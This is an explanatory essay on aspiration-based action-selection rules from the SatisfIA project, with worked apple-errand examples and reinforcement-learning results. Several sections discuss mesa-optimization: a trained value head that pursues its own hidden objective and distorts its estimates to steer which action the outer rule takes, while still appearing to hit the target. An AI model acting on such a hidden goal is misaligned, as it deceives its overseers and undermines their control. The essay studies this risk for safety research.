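# Inner optimization beneath a non-maximizing action-selection rule

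## What is an aspiration rule, and what could be optimizing beneath it?

An aspiration rule picks an artificial agent's actions so that the expected value of some quantity equals a set target. A textbook agent instead takes whichever action has the highest expected score under a function that scores outcomes. Many AI safety researchers distrust the textbook design because a scoring function that omits something people care about may give its highest score to a world nobody would choose. An aspiration rule does not maximize a score, but it governs only the choice of action. The estimates and plans it works from may come from trained neural networks, and training can, at least in principle, produce a network that itself searches for whatever scores highest on some criterion.

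### Three ways to ask for apples

The standard example is a household robot that goes out for apples about once a week. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about 5 in reserve, so when x apples are left, it asks the robot for 21 + (5 − x). If 3 are left, it asks for 23. The evaluation metric, which is the quantity the robot tracks, is the stock of apples. The changes in that stock over one errand add up to the Total.

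If the household asks for "as many as possible", the robot is a maximizer, which searches for the action with the highest expected Total and takes it, even if that empties the market. If the household asks for "at least 23", the robot is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that reaches the set level. A satisficer may still maximize, because 400 apples also meet the request. Asking for "23 in expectation" rules that out, since a robot certain to come home with 400 apples has an expected Total of 400. The aspiration in this request is 23. An aspiration can also be an interval (23, give or take 2) or, when the robot tracks several metrics, a set, such as at least two apples and one pear at no more than a euro apiece.

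An expectation alone is a loose constraint. A robot that tosses a coin and brings home either 46 apples or none also has an expected Total of 23. A household that shops every week can tolerate some variation because the errors average out, but it would want the swings kept small. The designers treat that as a separate requirement.

Satisficing is a much older idea than the aspiration rule. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" and do not, in general, "optimize". *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the idea to 1955. Simon's paper of that year, reprinted by Competition Policy International, defines an aspiration level as the boundary between the satisfactory and the unsatisfactory. So the word "aspiration" comes from satisficing, but in an aspiration rule it means a target to hit rather than a minimum to reach.

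A floor gives weak protection against maximizing, for two reasons. First, it may be set too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) considers a floor midway between the average payoffs of the best option and the runner-up. Only the best option then qualifies, so satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing. Second, an agent with a modest floor may still try to make success as likely as possible. An agent ordered to make a billion paperclips, and no more, might go to extraordinary lengths to raise its odds of success from 99 per cent to 99.9.

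SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies the third kind of request, a set number in expectation. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an early version of the work, describes "ℵ-aspiring agents", whose goal is an expected gain of exactly ℵ. To address the worry about odds, Heitzig has the user also specify a desired probability of success, well below 100 per cent. This needs no new method, because the probability of success is itself an expected Total if every acceptable end state counts as 1 and every other as 0.

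SatisfIA also distinguishes itself from satisficing by not assuming that higher values of its metrics are better. A satisficer has a function for which more is better, but stops before reaching the maximum. For global mean temperature, by contrast, the project would have a climate-managing system keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. The project also appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. That argument is weaker than it looks, since an aspiration is a target too. An aspiration does reduce the pressure on the measure, though, because an agent aiming for 23 apples has no reason to exploit every flaw in the count that would let it record 400.

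### The rule and the parts that feed it

Heitzig's team divides the agent into a part that holds its knowledge of its surroundings and a decision algorithm that turns that knowledge into actions. The team's working hypothesis is that engineers must write the decision algorithm by hand, so that people know its principles in advance and can verify its properties. This excludes a single large network that maps observations straight to actions. The hand-written algorithm is the outer rule, and a component is any trained part that supplies it with values, predictions, candidate actions or plans.

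| Component | What it supplies | On the apple errand |
|---|---|---|
| Value head, a trained output that estimates the expected future Total | A number or range for each state or action | "From the market, between 3 and 6 apples" |
| World model, which predicts what follows from each action | Possible next states and their probabilities | A one-in-three chance that the bus arrives after closing time |
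| Chain of thought, the text a language model writes before it answers | Candidate plans, often with reasons for and against | A comparison of two shops, followed by a proposal |

The outer rule's only information about the world comes from the value head. If the value head puts an action at 23 apples, the rule treats it as a 23-apple action. The team's theoretical work starts by assuming a fixed world model that is good enough to plan with, and postpones the problems of learning. That is a sensible order for the mathematics, but it leaves open how a trained component arrives at its estimates.

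### What makes an agent a maximizer

The project defines its terms by the procedure an algorithm follows. An optimization algorithm takes a function *f*, calculates or approximates the point *x* at which *f* is largest (or smallest), and returns *x*. A maximizer is an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function, uses an optimization algorithm to find the action with the highest predicted expected value, and outputs that action.

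An agent isn't a maximizer merely because its actions maximize something, since every agent's actions do. For any deterministic program *P* that turns an input *x* into an output *P*(*x*), we can define *f*(*x*, *y*) as 1 if *y* = *P*(*x*) and 0 otherwise. The program's output then maximizes *f* on every input. The same construction works for a thermostat or a robot that never leaves the house. But *f* is defined from what the program already does, so it doesn't explain how the program works. Heitzig distinguishes being functionally equivalent to a maximizer from being one.

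A commenter on Heitzig's public account of his lab's plans argued that an agent that optimizes nothing is not a coherent concept. If an agent never makes a circular series of trades that leaves it poorer, the commenter said, then some utility function describes its preferences. The commenter also asked whether a paperclip maximizer that pauses for one second in every hundred would count as a non-optimizer, since strictly speaking it no longer maximizes paperclips.

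By the procedural definition, an agent that pauses for one second in every hundred still counts as a maximizer, because for the other 99 seconds its decision algorithm takes a function, searches for the action with the highest expected value and outputs it. The pause reduces the number of paperclips by perhaps one per cent, and by less if the agent leaves its machines running. Under a definition based only on results, this agent would count as non-maximizing, because its output falls short of the maximum. Heitzig gave no verdict on the pausing agent. He replied that one can always find a function to fit given behaviour, that this is trivial, and that the problem is behaviour that an agent or its learning algorithm selects by maximizing.

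That reply seems right, but it is harder to apply if an engineer writes the pause as a separate piece of code and leaves the search for paperclips to a trained network underneath. The top layer then contains no search. It only passes actions on for 99 seconds and withholds them for one. Anyone who applied the definition to the top layer alone would wrongly conclude that the agent is not a maximizer. So the definition works only once somebody has settled which computations belong to the decision algorithm, which is difficult in an agent with trained components. The project acknowledges the related problem that its agent might cause other agents to maximize on its behalf, but a rule against that is outside its present scope.

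Another participant in the exchange thought maximization was a distraction from the core problem, which is a highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours, whatever form those goals take. Heitzig accepted that power is useful for many kinds of goal, but said he had not yet seen a formal argument that a non-maximizer would come to seek power as readily as a maximizer.

### Trained parts that search

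*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for what may happen inside a component. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Like Heitzig's definition, this one depends on what happens inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; the optimizer was the person who designed it. One can assign the cap the objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap, but this is the same empty function as in the argument above.

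Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of a network for one that scores well. The network it finds may also be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*) and call the criterion used in its internal search the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself when the algorithm it implements is a search, not to a smaller agent inside the network.

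In Hubinger and colleagues' account, the trained network takes actions directly, whereas an aspiration rule chooses the action using the output of a component beneath it. Their example of TreeQN still applies. TreeQN is a game-playing system that estimates the value of each action partly by running a tree search, which looks ahead through branching sequences of moves. Its designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm from training alone. The result would be a value head with an optimizer inside it.

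"Inner optimization" can therefore mean any search inside a component for whatever scores highest on some criterion. This covers at least three situations, some more worrying than others.

In the mildest case, an engineer has put the maximum there on purpose. Strong chess programs run a hand-written tree search, and SatisfIA's algorithm computes the highest Total still attainable as one of its inputs. Even a satisficing rule may maximize something at every step. The rule that Shinriki and colleagues analyse, for an agent choosing repeatedly among slot machines, multiplies each machine's share of past plays by the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the satisfactory level, then plays the machine with the highest score. If the level is 0.50, a machine with 60 of the last 100 plays and an average of 0.60 scores 0.060. One with the other 40 plays and an average of 0.62 scores 0.048, so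 the rule stays with the machine that has paid slightly less. Anyone can see from the formula that the rule maximizes this score rather than expected payoff.

Training may also produce a search that nobody wrote but that serves a component's assigned task. For example, a value head that must estimate the largest number of apples still within reach could simulate shopping trips and report the highest count. This search maximizes apples across the simulated trips, but it only produces an accurate estimate and doesn't acquire any apples.

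The worrying case is a learned search that serves a component objective, meaning a goal about the world that is distinct from accuracy at the component's own task. A value head with such a goal would use its estimates to influence which action the outer rule takes, and it could still score well in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the difference between the two goals shows only when the agent meets a blue door.

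The criterion inside the search will not always reveal which of the last two situations holds. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* points out that training ranks whole systems, whereas a search inside a system ranks plans or outputs. Because the two criteria apply to different sorts of thing, the post concludes that one cannot, in general, speak of their agreeing. A reader replied that two robots, one pursuing paperclips and one pursuing staples, also search over different actions, but can be compared by the outcomes they push the world toward. For components, the reply is the more useful guide. Both value heads in the preceding paragraphs might rank imagined trips by how many apples they yield, but they differ in whether the result goes into an honest estimate or into an attempt to get more apples.

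Knowing who wrote the search doesn't settle the matter either. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* describes systems in which people write the planning algorithm by hand and the goals form later, as the system learns from reward signals. An engineer could read every line of such a planner without learning its goals, so as a component it would belong with the worrying cases even though people designed its search.

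These distinctions are not sharp. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. But the distinctions are clear enough to ask two questions about an agent with an aspiration rule on top. Does a rule that never maximizes put any limit on the optimization in the components that feed it? And could one of those components pursue a maximizing objective of its own while the robot kept bringing home about 23 apples each week?

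## How does the rule pick actions, and where does it already compute a maximum?

In SatisfIA's basic decision rule, Algorithm 1, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected Totals it could still reach, then picks actions whose results average out to the aspiration. Calculating the highest expected Total requires maximizing, because it is what a maximizer would get on average, but picking the actions does not.

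*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the rule for a simple kind of world, a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. There are finitely many states, and the agent never returns to one it has left. The designers call each step's change in the evaluation metric the Delta. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, uses the same set-up with rewards in place of Deltas.

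### From a range to an action

A policy is a complete plan that says which action to take in every state. Before the episode starts, the agent calculates two numbers for each state *s*: V⁺(*s*), the expected future Total under the policy that makes it as large as possible, and V⁻(*s*), the same under the policy that makes it as small as possible. Q⁺(*s*, *a*) and Q⁻(*s*, *a*) are the corresponding numbers once the agent has committed itself to action *a*. The upper pair comes from the Bellman equations, which tie the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

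V⁺(*s*) = the largest Q⁺(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*

Q⁺(*s*, *a*) = the average of Delta + V⁺(*s′*) over the possible next states *s′*, weighted by their probabilities

The future Total is zero once an episode has ended, so the agent can work backwards from the end. It computes the lower pair, V⁻ and Q⁻, in the same way, but with "smallest" in place of "largest". The state's feasibility interval runs from V⁻(*s*) to V⁺(*s*), and the action's runs from Q⁻(*s*, *a*) to Q⁺(*s*, *a*). The agent then repeats five steps until the episode ends.

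1. For each action, it finds the point in the action's interval that lies nearest to its current aspiration. This point is the action-aspiration. If the current aspiration already lies inside the interval, the two are equal. If it lies outside, the agent "clips" it to the nearer end.
2. It chooses one under-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no higher than the current aspiration, and one over-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no lower. Any such pair will do, and one always exists, because some action reaches the top of the state's interval and some action reaches the bottom.
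3. It calculates how far the current aspiration lies along the way from the lower action-aspiration to the higher one, as a fraction *p*. It takes the over-achieving action with probability *p* and the under-achieving one otherwise. If the two action-aspirations are equal, any *p* works, and the algorithm uses one half.
4. It carries out the action and observes the next state.
5. It sets a new aspiration. If the action-aspiration lay a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the new aspiration lies the same fraction of the way up the next state's interval.

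The published example is a small version of the apple errand. The robot can walk to the market, take the bus, or stay at home. Walking always gets it there. The bus has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time, and otherwise the robot comes home with nothing. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. The feasible range from the market is therefore 3 to 6 apples, and taking the bus gives an expected two-thirds of that, or 2 to 4.

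| Action | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration when the robot's aspiration is 2.5 | Action-aspiration when it is 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 and the robot picks staying at home and walking as its two candidates. The aspiration lies 5/6 of the way from 0 to 3, so the robot walks with probability 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, it arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 and buys one pack. The expected result is 5/6 of 3, or 2.5, which matches the original aspiration.

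If the robot's candidates are staying at home and the bus, the bus matches the aspiration exactly, so *p* is 1 and the robot takes the bus. An action-aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can't buy 3.75 apples, so it mixes again, buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4. If it misses the market, its aspiration drops to 0. Two-thirds of 3.75 is again 2.5. The aspiration rises after a successful trip because successful trips have to make up for failed ones.

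An aspiration of 3.5 lies within the intervals for both walking and the bus, so the robot can toss a coin to choose between them. If it walks, it reaches the market still aiming for 3.5. If it catches the bus, it arrives aiming for 5.25.

### Why the average comes out right

The team proves that Algorithm 1 makes the expected Total equal to the aspiration if the starting aspiration lies in the starting state's feasibility interval and the world model predicts state transitions correctly.

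The proof works backwards. At the end of an episode, the only feasible aspiration is 0 and the future Total is 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every state that could come next. Since λ is the same whichever state does come next, the average of Delta plus the new aspiration is

(1 − λ) × [average of Delta + V⁻(*s′*)] + λ × [average of Delta + V⁺(*s′*)].

By the Bellman equations, the two averages in brackets are Q⁻(*s*, *a*) and Q⁺(*s*, *a*). The whole expression therefore equals the action-aspiration, which is the point a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval. Step 3 chooses *p* so that the two action-aspirations average to the state's aspiration. So the claim also holds one step earlier, and repeating the argument extends it back to the start.

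The rescaling implicitly reduces the agent's target by the number of apples it has already bought, because the action's interval includes the Delta of the coming step and the next state's interval no longer does.

The condition on the world model matters. Suppose the bus arrives in time on only one trip in three, but the model's estimate is still two in three. The robot takes the bus, aims for 3.75 apples whenever it reaches the market, and brings home 1.25 on average, half of what the household asked for. The algorithm's calculations are correct, but they start from a wrong probability. A false estimate from a trained component would distort the result in the same way.

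Even with a perfect model, the guarantee doesn't make the agent moderate, since a much cruder rule has the same guarantee. The aspiration of 2.5 lies 5/12 of the way from 0 to 6, so a robot could maximize for the whole errand with probability 5/12 and minimize otherwise. It would bring home either six apples or none, with an average of 2.5. The team points out that an agent using this rule to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Algorithm 1 differs from this rule by using intermediate actions, but the theorem holds for any pair of candidates that step 2 allows, so it barely constrains which ones the agent uses.

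### When the agent follows the maximum

Clipping can still make the agent minimize or maximize for the rest of the episode. If neither candidate's interval contains the aspiration, the over-achieving action's interval lies wholly above it and the under-achieving action's lies wholly below. If the agent takes the over-achieving action, it then aims for the bottom of that action's interval. λ is 0 and stays at 0, so the agent minimizes. This happens to the robot that walks with an aspiration of 3 and buys as little as the market allows. If the agent takes the under-achieving action, λ is 1 and it maximizes.

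In the published errand, the under-achieving action is staying at home, which leaves nothing to maximize. To see the problem, suppose the robot could also order a crate of exactly 12 apples, and the household wanted 8. Walking to the market yields at most 6 apples, so the action-aspiration is 6 for walking and 12 for ordering the crate. The robot orders the crate with probability (8 − 6)/(12 − 6), or 1/3. With probability 2/3, it walks to the market and buys as many apples as it can.

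This is maximizing, but unlike an ordinary maximizer, the agent does it only when even the best result it can expect after that action falls short of its aspiration. If the market sold 400 apples, walking's interval would contain 8, and the robot would aim for 8. The danger is that a maximizing agent will take the action that yields a fraction of an apple more, whatever that action does to things the metric leaves out.

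The designers could avoid the ends of the intervals by rescaling the aspiration in step 1 instead of clipping it, but they decided against this because the results would vary too much. Their example is an agent that can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has an aspiration of one apple in total. With rescaling, it tosses a coin on both days and ends up with none or two half the time. With clipping, it always gets exactly one because it goes to an end of the interval on the second day. It minimizes if it bought an apple on the first day and maximizes, by buying one, if it didn't.

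A better solution, which the post mentions only briefly, is to build the intervals from two more moderate policies. The agent doesn't need to know everything that is feasible to bring home 2.5 apples, so it doesn't need V⁺. Suppose one reference policy stays at home, the other walks, and both would buy a single pack if they were at the market. The range from home is then 0 to 3. Walking is worth 3 and the bus 2, so a coin toss between them gives 2.5. The possibility of a second pack never enters the calculation. The proof still holds because it uses the Bellman averages for two fixed policies and doesn't require those policies to be extreme. The drawback is that a request for five apples would look infeasible when it isn't.

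### Does this break the project's own hypothesis?

*Aspiration-based designs 2* is part of a series whose opening post, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024), lists the project's working hypotheses. Hypothesis III rules out maximizing anything that depends only on the world's state or its trajectory, the course it takes over time. The Total is a function of the trajectory, and V⁺ is the Total's highest expected value. Read literally, Hypothesis III therefore rules out Algorithm 1, which computes V⁺ before the robot acts.

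The explanation under the hypothesis is narrower. It forbids an agent from *aiming* to maximize such a function. It also allows optimizing functions that don't depend only on the world, such as the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. That second allowance doesn't cover V⁺. The expected Total does depend on the policy, but so does the expected score of any textbook maximizer, so an exemption on that basis would leave nothing forbidden.

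So the defence has to depend on the word "aiming". A maximizer outputs the action that its search finds, whereas Algorithm 1 normally uses only the height of the maximum, as one end of a scale on which to place its aspiration. For example, a robot that knows it could get six apples, but randomizes between walking and staying at home to get 2.5 on average, comes back with three or none. Pursuing a maximum means choosing actions because they lead to it, which an agent need not do to calculate how high it is. This difference affects how the agent behaves, and I see no good reason to read Hypothesis III as forbidding the calculation.

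In the code, though, the difference is small. To know the value of the best action in each state, the robot has to identify that action, so it has a complete maximizing policy before it sets out. If asked for six apples, it will follow that policy, because the theorem also covers targets at the top of the interval. SatisfIA aims for goals that don't refer to an objective function. "2.5 apples" is such a goal, but the procedure for reaching it still refers to a maximum.

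The case of the crate is harder to defend. The robot works out which action yields the most apples and takes it, which fits the project's definition of a maximizer. It aims for 6 apples because that is the most the market will sell. If the market sold up to 7, the robot would aim for 7, though it would never aim higher than 8. During that part of the episode the robot is pursuing a maximum, which Hypothesis III rules out on either reading.

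A commenter on *Aspiration-based designs 2* identified another place where optimization could occur. An agent could search for the policies whose expected Totals come closest to the target, but the commenter warned that these "might involve inner optimization for exactly that target". The commenter thought it would be better to draw policies from a mostly safe distribution and mix them, and the team replied, "Exactly!" Algorithm 1 makes this possible because it hits the target by adjusting the mixing probability, so the candidate policies can miss it, but the algorithm doesn't supply the mostly safe distribution.

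### More than one metric

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to any number *d* of metrics, such as the apples, oranges and money a household may care about. The aspiration becomes a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes.

The feasible range also becomes a shape, which may have many corners. The agent therefore uses a simpler shape inside it, a simplex with *d* + 1 corners (a triangle for two metrics, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner gives the expected Totals of one reference policy. If the aspiration set overlaps the starting state's simplex, the agent can fulfil the aspiration.

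Finding the reference policies also involves maximization. Dima and colleagues prove that every corner of the full feasible shape belongs to a policy that maximizes some weighted combination of the metrics, such as twice the apples minus the money. The simplex doesn't have to reach those corners, since it only has to contain a point of the aspiration set, but their method for finding reference policies still searches for a best action in every state. It fixes a point in the aspiration set, picks a direction, and chooses the actions whose expected Totals lie most nearly in that direction from a share of the fixed point. It then tries more directions until *d* + 1 of the corners it has found enclose the point. The search maximizes alignment with a direction rather than distance along it, which is a milder criterion but still one about the world. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how many policies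 the search has to try, but their experiments suggest that the number grows in proportion to *d*.

The agent picks one candidate freely from all the available actions, and one more for each corner of the simplex, to pull the average back if the free choice misses the aspiration set. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that candidate makes feasible. It then finds probabilities for the candidates with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The program makes the free candidate as likely as possible while keeping the mixture inside the aspiration set.

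With apples alone, suppose the aspiration is anything from 2 to 3, the free candidate is walking, and the counterweight is staying at home. If the robot keeps the aspiration's full width, walking's share becomes 3 to 4, and the robot can walk with a probability of at most 3/4, because three-quarters of 4 is 3. If it shrinks walking's share to the single value 3, it can walk for certain and buy one pack. Shrinking the share gives the robot more freedom in its current choice but less in later ones.

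Hypothesis III allows this maximization because the linear program maximizes a probability in the agent's own policy, not the number of apples. The effect of the maximization depends on how the free candidate is picked. If some process picked it by maximizing a score, the linear program would give the maximizer's choice the highest probability the aspiration permits. Dima and colleagues advise against letting any criterion fully determine the choice. They suggest drawing candidates at random, giving lower probability to actions that score worse on safety. They add that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way, which is true only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones.

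One criterion they propose is the "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability that the agent could cause in the world's future. Calculating it means finding the policy that would cause the most disorder. On the apple errand, staying at home leaves one possible future. Walking leaves two, one pack or two packs, and the most disorderly policy makes them equally likely. The bus leaves three, and the most disorderly policy gives each a probability of one-third. The disordering potentials are the logarithms of 1, 2 and 3, so this criterion favours staying at home over walking and walking over the bus. The agent calculates this maximum without pursuing it, and uses the result to favour actions with less potential for disorder.

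Performance criteria can favour the wrong action. As a simple way to keep the Total from varying much, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions whose aspirations are close to the current one. With an aspiration of 2.5 apples, this favours the bus, which matches it exactly. But the bus has a standard deviation of about 2.1 apples, against 1.1 for the mixture of walking and staying at home. Their more demanding alternative, which calculates the variance over the whole remaining episode, would detect this difference.

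The same procedure can make a satisficer less likely to maximize. Suppose the household asks for at least 2.5 apples, so the aspiration runs from 2.5 to the maximum of 6. If the robot chooses the bus as its free candidate, it shrinks the aspiration to the bus's range of 2 to 4. If it then reaches the market, it keeps the width of that range, and its aspiration becomes 3.5 to 5.5. Always buying two packs would give 6 apples, which is now too many, so the robot has to mix that action with others.

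All of this assumes that the agent can calculate the values of its reference policies exactly. Dima and colleagues note that reinforcement learning could approximate these values when the environment is too complex for exact calculation. They report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest this approach is viable.

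## What happens when the rule runs on learned values?

An aspiration rule can hit its target with learned values, but so far only in very simple environments. The rescaling form of the rule also does so only after the value head has learned how large the values are. The main evidence comes from *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (2023) by Clément Dumas, who worked as an intern in Heitzig's group. Dumas replaced the maximizing step in two standard learning methods with a rule that aims for a set return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so it corresponds to the Total. Dumas calls these agents satisficers, although they aim for an expected return of exactly ℵ rather than at least ℵ.

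The trials are small, and Dumas's project page, *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the work as a final-year bachelor's internship. They are still the most direct test of the rule on trained value heads, because Dumas's agents had to learn the values that Algorithm 1 assumes are exact.

### A point between the worst action and the best

Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent has received a reward *r* and reached a new state *s′*. It calculates an update target,

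*y* = *r* + γ × (the largest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) over all next actions *a′*),

and moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a little way towards *y*. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. (The examples below set it to 1.) The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one in order to explore. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

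Dumas's first change was to replace "the largest" with a point somewhere between the smallest and the largest. The local relative aspiration, λ, says how far up that point lies. In every state the agent aims for

ℵ = smallest *Q* + λ × (largest *Q* − smallest *Q*),

and the update target becomes *r* plus γ times the same expression for the next state. With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes. If no action is worth exactly ℵ, the agent mixes the nearest action above with the nearest one below, in the same way as Algorithm 1. Another intern proved that the Q-learning estimates converge for every λ.

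Unfortunately, the same λ gives different returns in different environments. Suppose the agent can either stop and get nothing or go on to a second state, where one action gives a reward of 20 and the other gives 0. In the second state it takes the rewarded action with probability λ, so reaching that state is worth 20λ. Since stopping is worth 0, the agent goes on with probability λ, and its expected return is 20λ². With λ at one half, that is 5, a quarter of the maximum. If the agent had to make ten such choices in a row to get the reward, its expected return would be only about 35 per cent of the maximum even with a λ of 0.9.

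The relation is a straight line when actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state, which is true of a row of slot machines but not of most tasks. One could measure the curve for a given environment and read off the λ that gives the desired return, but each new environment would need a new curve. Dumas concludes that we can be certain only that an agent with λ below 1 doesn't maximize, and that it might still come close enough to try to exploit the reward.

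### Two ways to carry an aspiration forward

To ask for a return directly, the user has to give the agent an aspiration for the whole episode, and the agent has to adjust it after each step. The obvious method is to subtract what it has just received. Dumas calls this a hard update:

new ℵ = (ℵ − *r*) / γ.

A robot that aims for 23 apples and has bought 10 now aims for 13. Subtracting this way works as long as the robot can still get the remainder. In Dumas's counterexample, the agent aims for 10, and its first action yields 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it gets 15, its aspiration drops to −5, which no action can deliver, so it finishes with 15. If it gets 1, it collects the remaining 9 and finishes with 10. Its average is therefore 12.5 instead of the intended 10.

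A hard update can also fall short. In the earlier apple errand, a robot that has a target of 2.5 apples and takes the bus has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market, where the smallest purchase is a pack of three. With a hard update, its target is still 2.5 when it arrives, so it buys one pack. It doesn't buy more on successful trips to make up for the failed ones, so it averages 2 apples per errand.

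Aspiration rescaling does compensate, as Algorithm 1 does. Dumas's first version needs three learned estimates for each action:

- the return if the agent takes the action and then follows its usual policy;
- the return if it takes the action, makes the best choice at the next step, and only then follows its usual policy;
- the return if it makes the worst choice at the next step instead.

The position of the first estimate between the other two gives the λ for the next state, so the new aspiration is always feasible according to the estimates.

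Rescaling has two weaknesses once the values are learned. First, the three estimates depend on one another, so an error in one can upset the training of the others. Second, the rescaling formula doesn't include the reward the agent actually receives. This does no harm when the values are exact, because they already account for that reward. But if the estimates are too low and the agent has collected twice what they predicted, rescaling does nothing about the surplus during that episode. A hard update subtracts the real reward, so it can correct for the surplus if the agent can still stop collecting.

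### An upper bound from a policy that holds back

Near the end of the internship, Dumas tried to remove the dependence between the estimates with a variant called LRAR-DQN. It first trains two agents with fixed values of λ, one low and one high. Their fixed policies play the same role as the moderate reference policies in the planning version, and their value estimates provide the lower and upper bounds. The LRAR-DQN agent then clips its aspiration to each action's range as before.

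Engineers can train the two networks separately, and a user can change the aspiration afterwards without retraining either of them. If the higher λ is below 1, no component has to learn the maximizing policy. (Each network's update target still uses the largest of the next state's action values, but only as one end of a range.)

The drawback is again a lower ceiling, and in long tasks it could be much lower. In the two-step example, an upper agent with λ = 0.8 has an expected return of 20 × 0.64, or 12.8. A request for 15 would then look infeasible, although an agent that went for the reward at both steps would get 20.

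### Results in three small environments

Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy in each environment earns 1. Unless otherwise stated, each reported result averages 10 training runs, with 100 evaluations per run.

| Environment | Task | Return as λ rises | LRAR-DQN with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated bandit | Choose among slot-machine arms with noisy payoffs for a fixed number of rounds | Straight line | Matches the hard update after 1 million training steps |
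| Boat race | Move around a grid, earning 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and losing 1 for any other move | Roughly quadratic | Matches the hard update after 1 million training steps |
| Empty grid | Turn and walk to a goal square in the far corner, for a single reward that shrinks with the number of steps | Roughly quadratic, but noisy, with a drop at λ = 1 | Performs poorly |

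The results for fixed λ agree with the theory. The bandit gives a straight line because its arms affect only the current payoff, and the boat race gives a curve because each move changes what the boat can do next.

The first version of rescaling, with its three interdependent estimates, was unstable. Early in training, the estimates were badly scaled and led to poor choices. By the time they might have improved, the agent was exploring less and less, so it got stuck in a policy that missed its target. In the bandit, the estimates were so low that the agent treated most aspirations as infeasible and lowered them.

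Dumas corrected this by carrying the shortfall forward. If the agent's aspiration is 10 and the chosen action's estimate is 4, the agent adds the missing 6 to its next aspiration. This fixed the pessimism but caused overshooting. While the estimates are small, the growing aspiration exceeds all of them, and the agent's code then selects the action with the highest estimate. On the bandit, agents therefore overshot at the start of training, whatever their target was. Later they learned to avoid reward in the last rounds of an episode, and the average return fell to roughly the aspiration.

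Dumas also blended the two updates, with a parameter ρ that runs from 0 for a pure hard update to 1 for pure rescaling. Across ten aspirations, the agent came close to its targets only when ρ was small. A second parameter, which smoothed changes in λ from one step to the next, had no consistent effect.

With LRAR-DQN, the two agents that supply the bounds had already settled on their final policies after 100,000 steps in the bandit and the boat race, but their estimated returns were still too low. Training for 1 million steps did not change the results with hard updates, but it improved the results with rescaling until the two matched.

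LRAR-DQN did badly on the empty grid. Dumas suggests the two networks had learned about different parts of the room, because the low-λ agent mostly stayed in the top-left corner, where it starts, while the high-λ agent headed for the exit. An agent that steers between the two might then visit states on which one of the networks had little training. Dumas didn't test this explanation, but proposed continuing to train both networks while the combined agent chooses the actions. The grid is also a poor place to judge the aspiration rule, because ordinary DQN was unstable there. The drop at λ = 1 is a failure of plain maximizing. Dumas also had no time to tune the training settings.

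### Why the right ranking is not enough

Dumas's explanation for these results is that a maximizer can act well even if every estimate from its value head is wrong, as long as the best action ranks first. Aspiration rescaling uses the estimated values themselves, so it needs them to be accurate.

Suppose a robot at a market can buy no apples, one pack of 3, or two packs totaling 6, and its value head outputs half the true value for each option.

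| Purchase | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One pack | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two packs | 6 | 3 |

A maximizer buys two packs whichever column it uses. An aspiration of 2.5 lies two-thirds of the way between the learned values of 1.5 and 3, so a robot with that aspiration buys two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack otherwise. It brings home 5 apples on average, twice what the household wanted. If the household asks for 4, which is higher than any learned value, the robot buys two packs every time.

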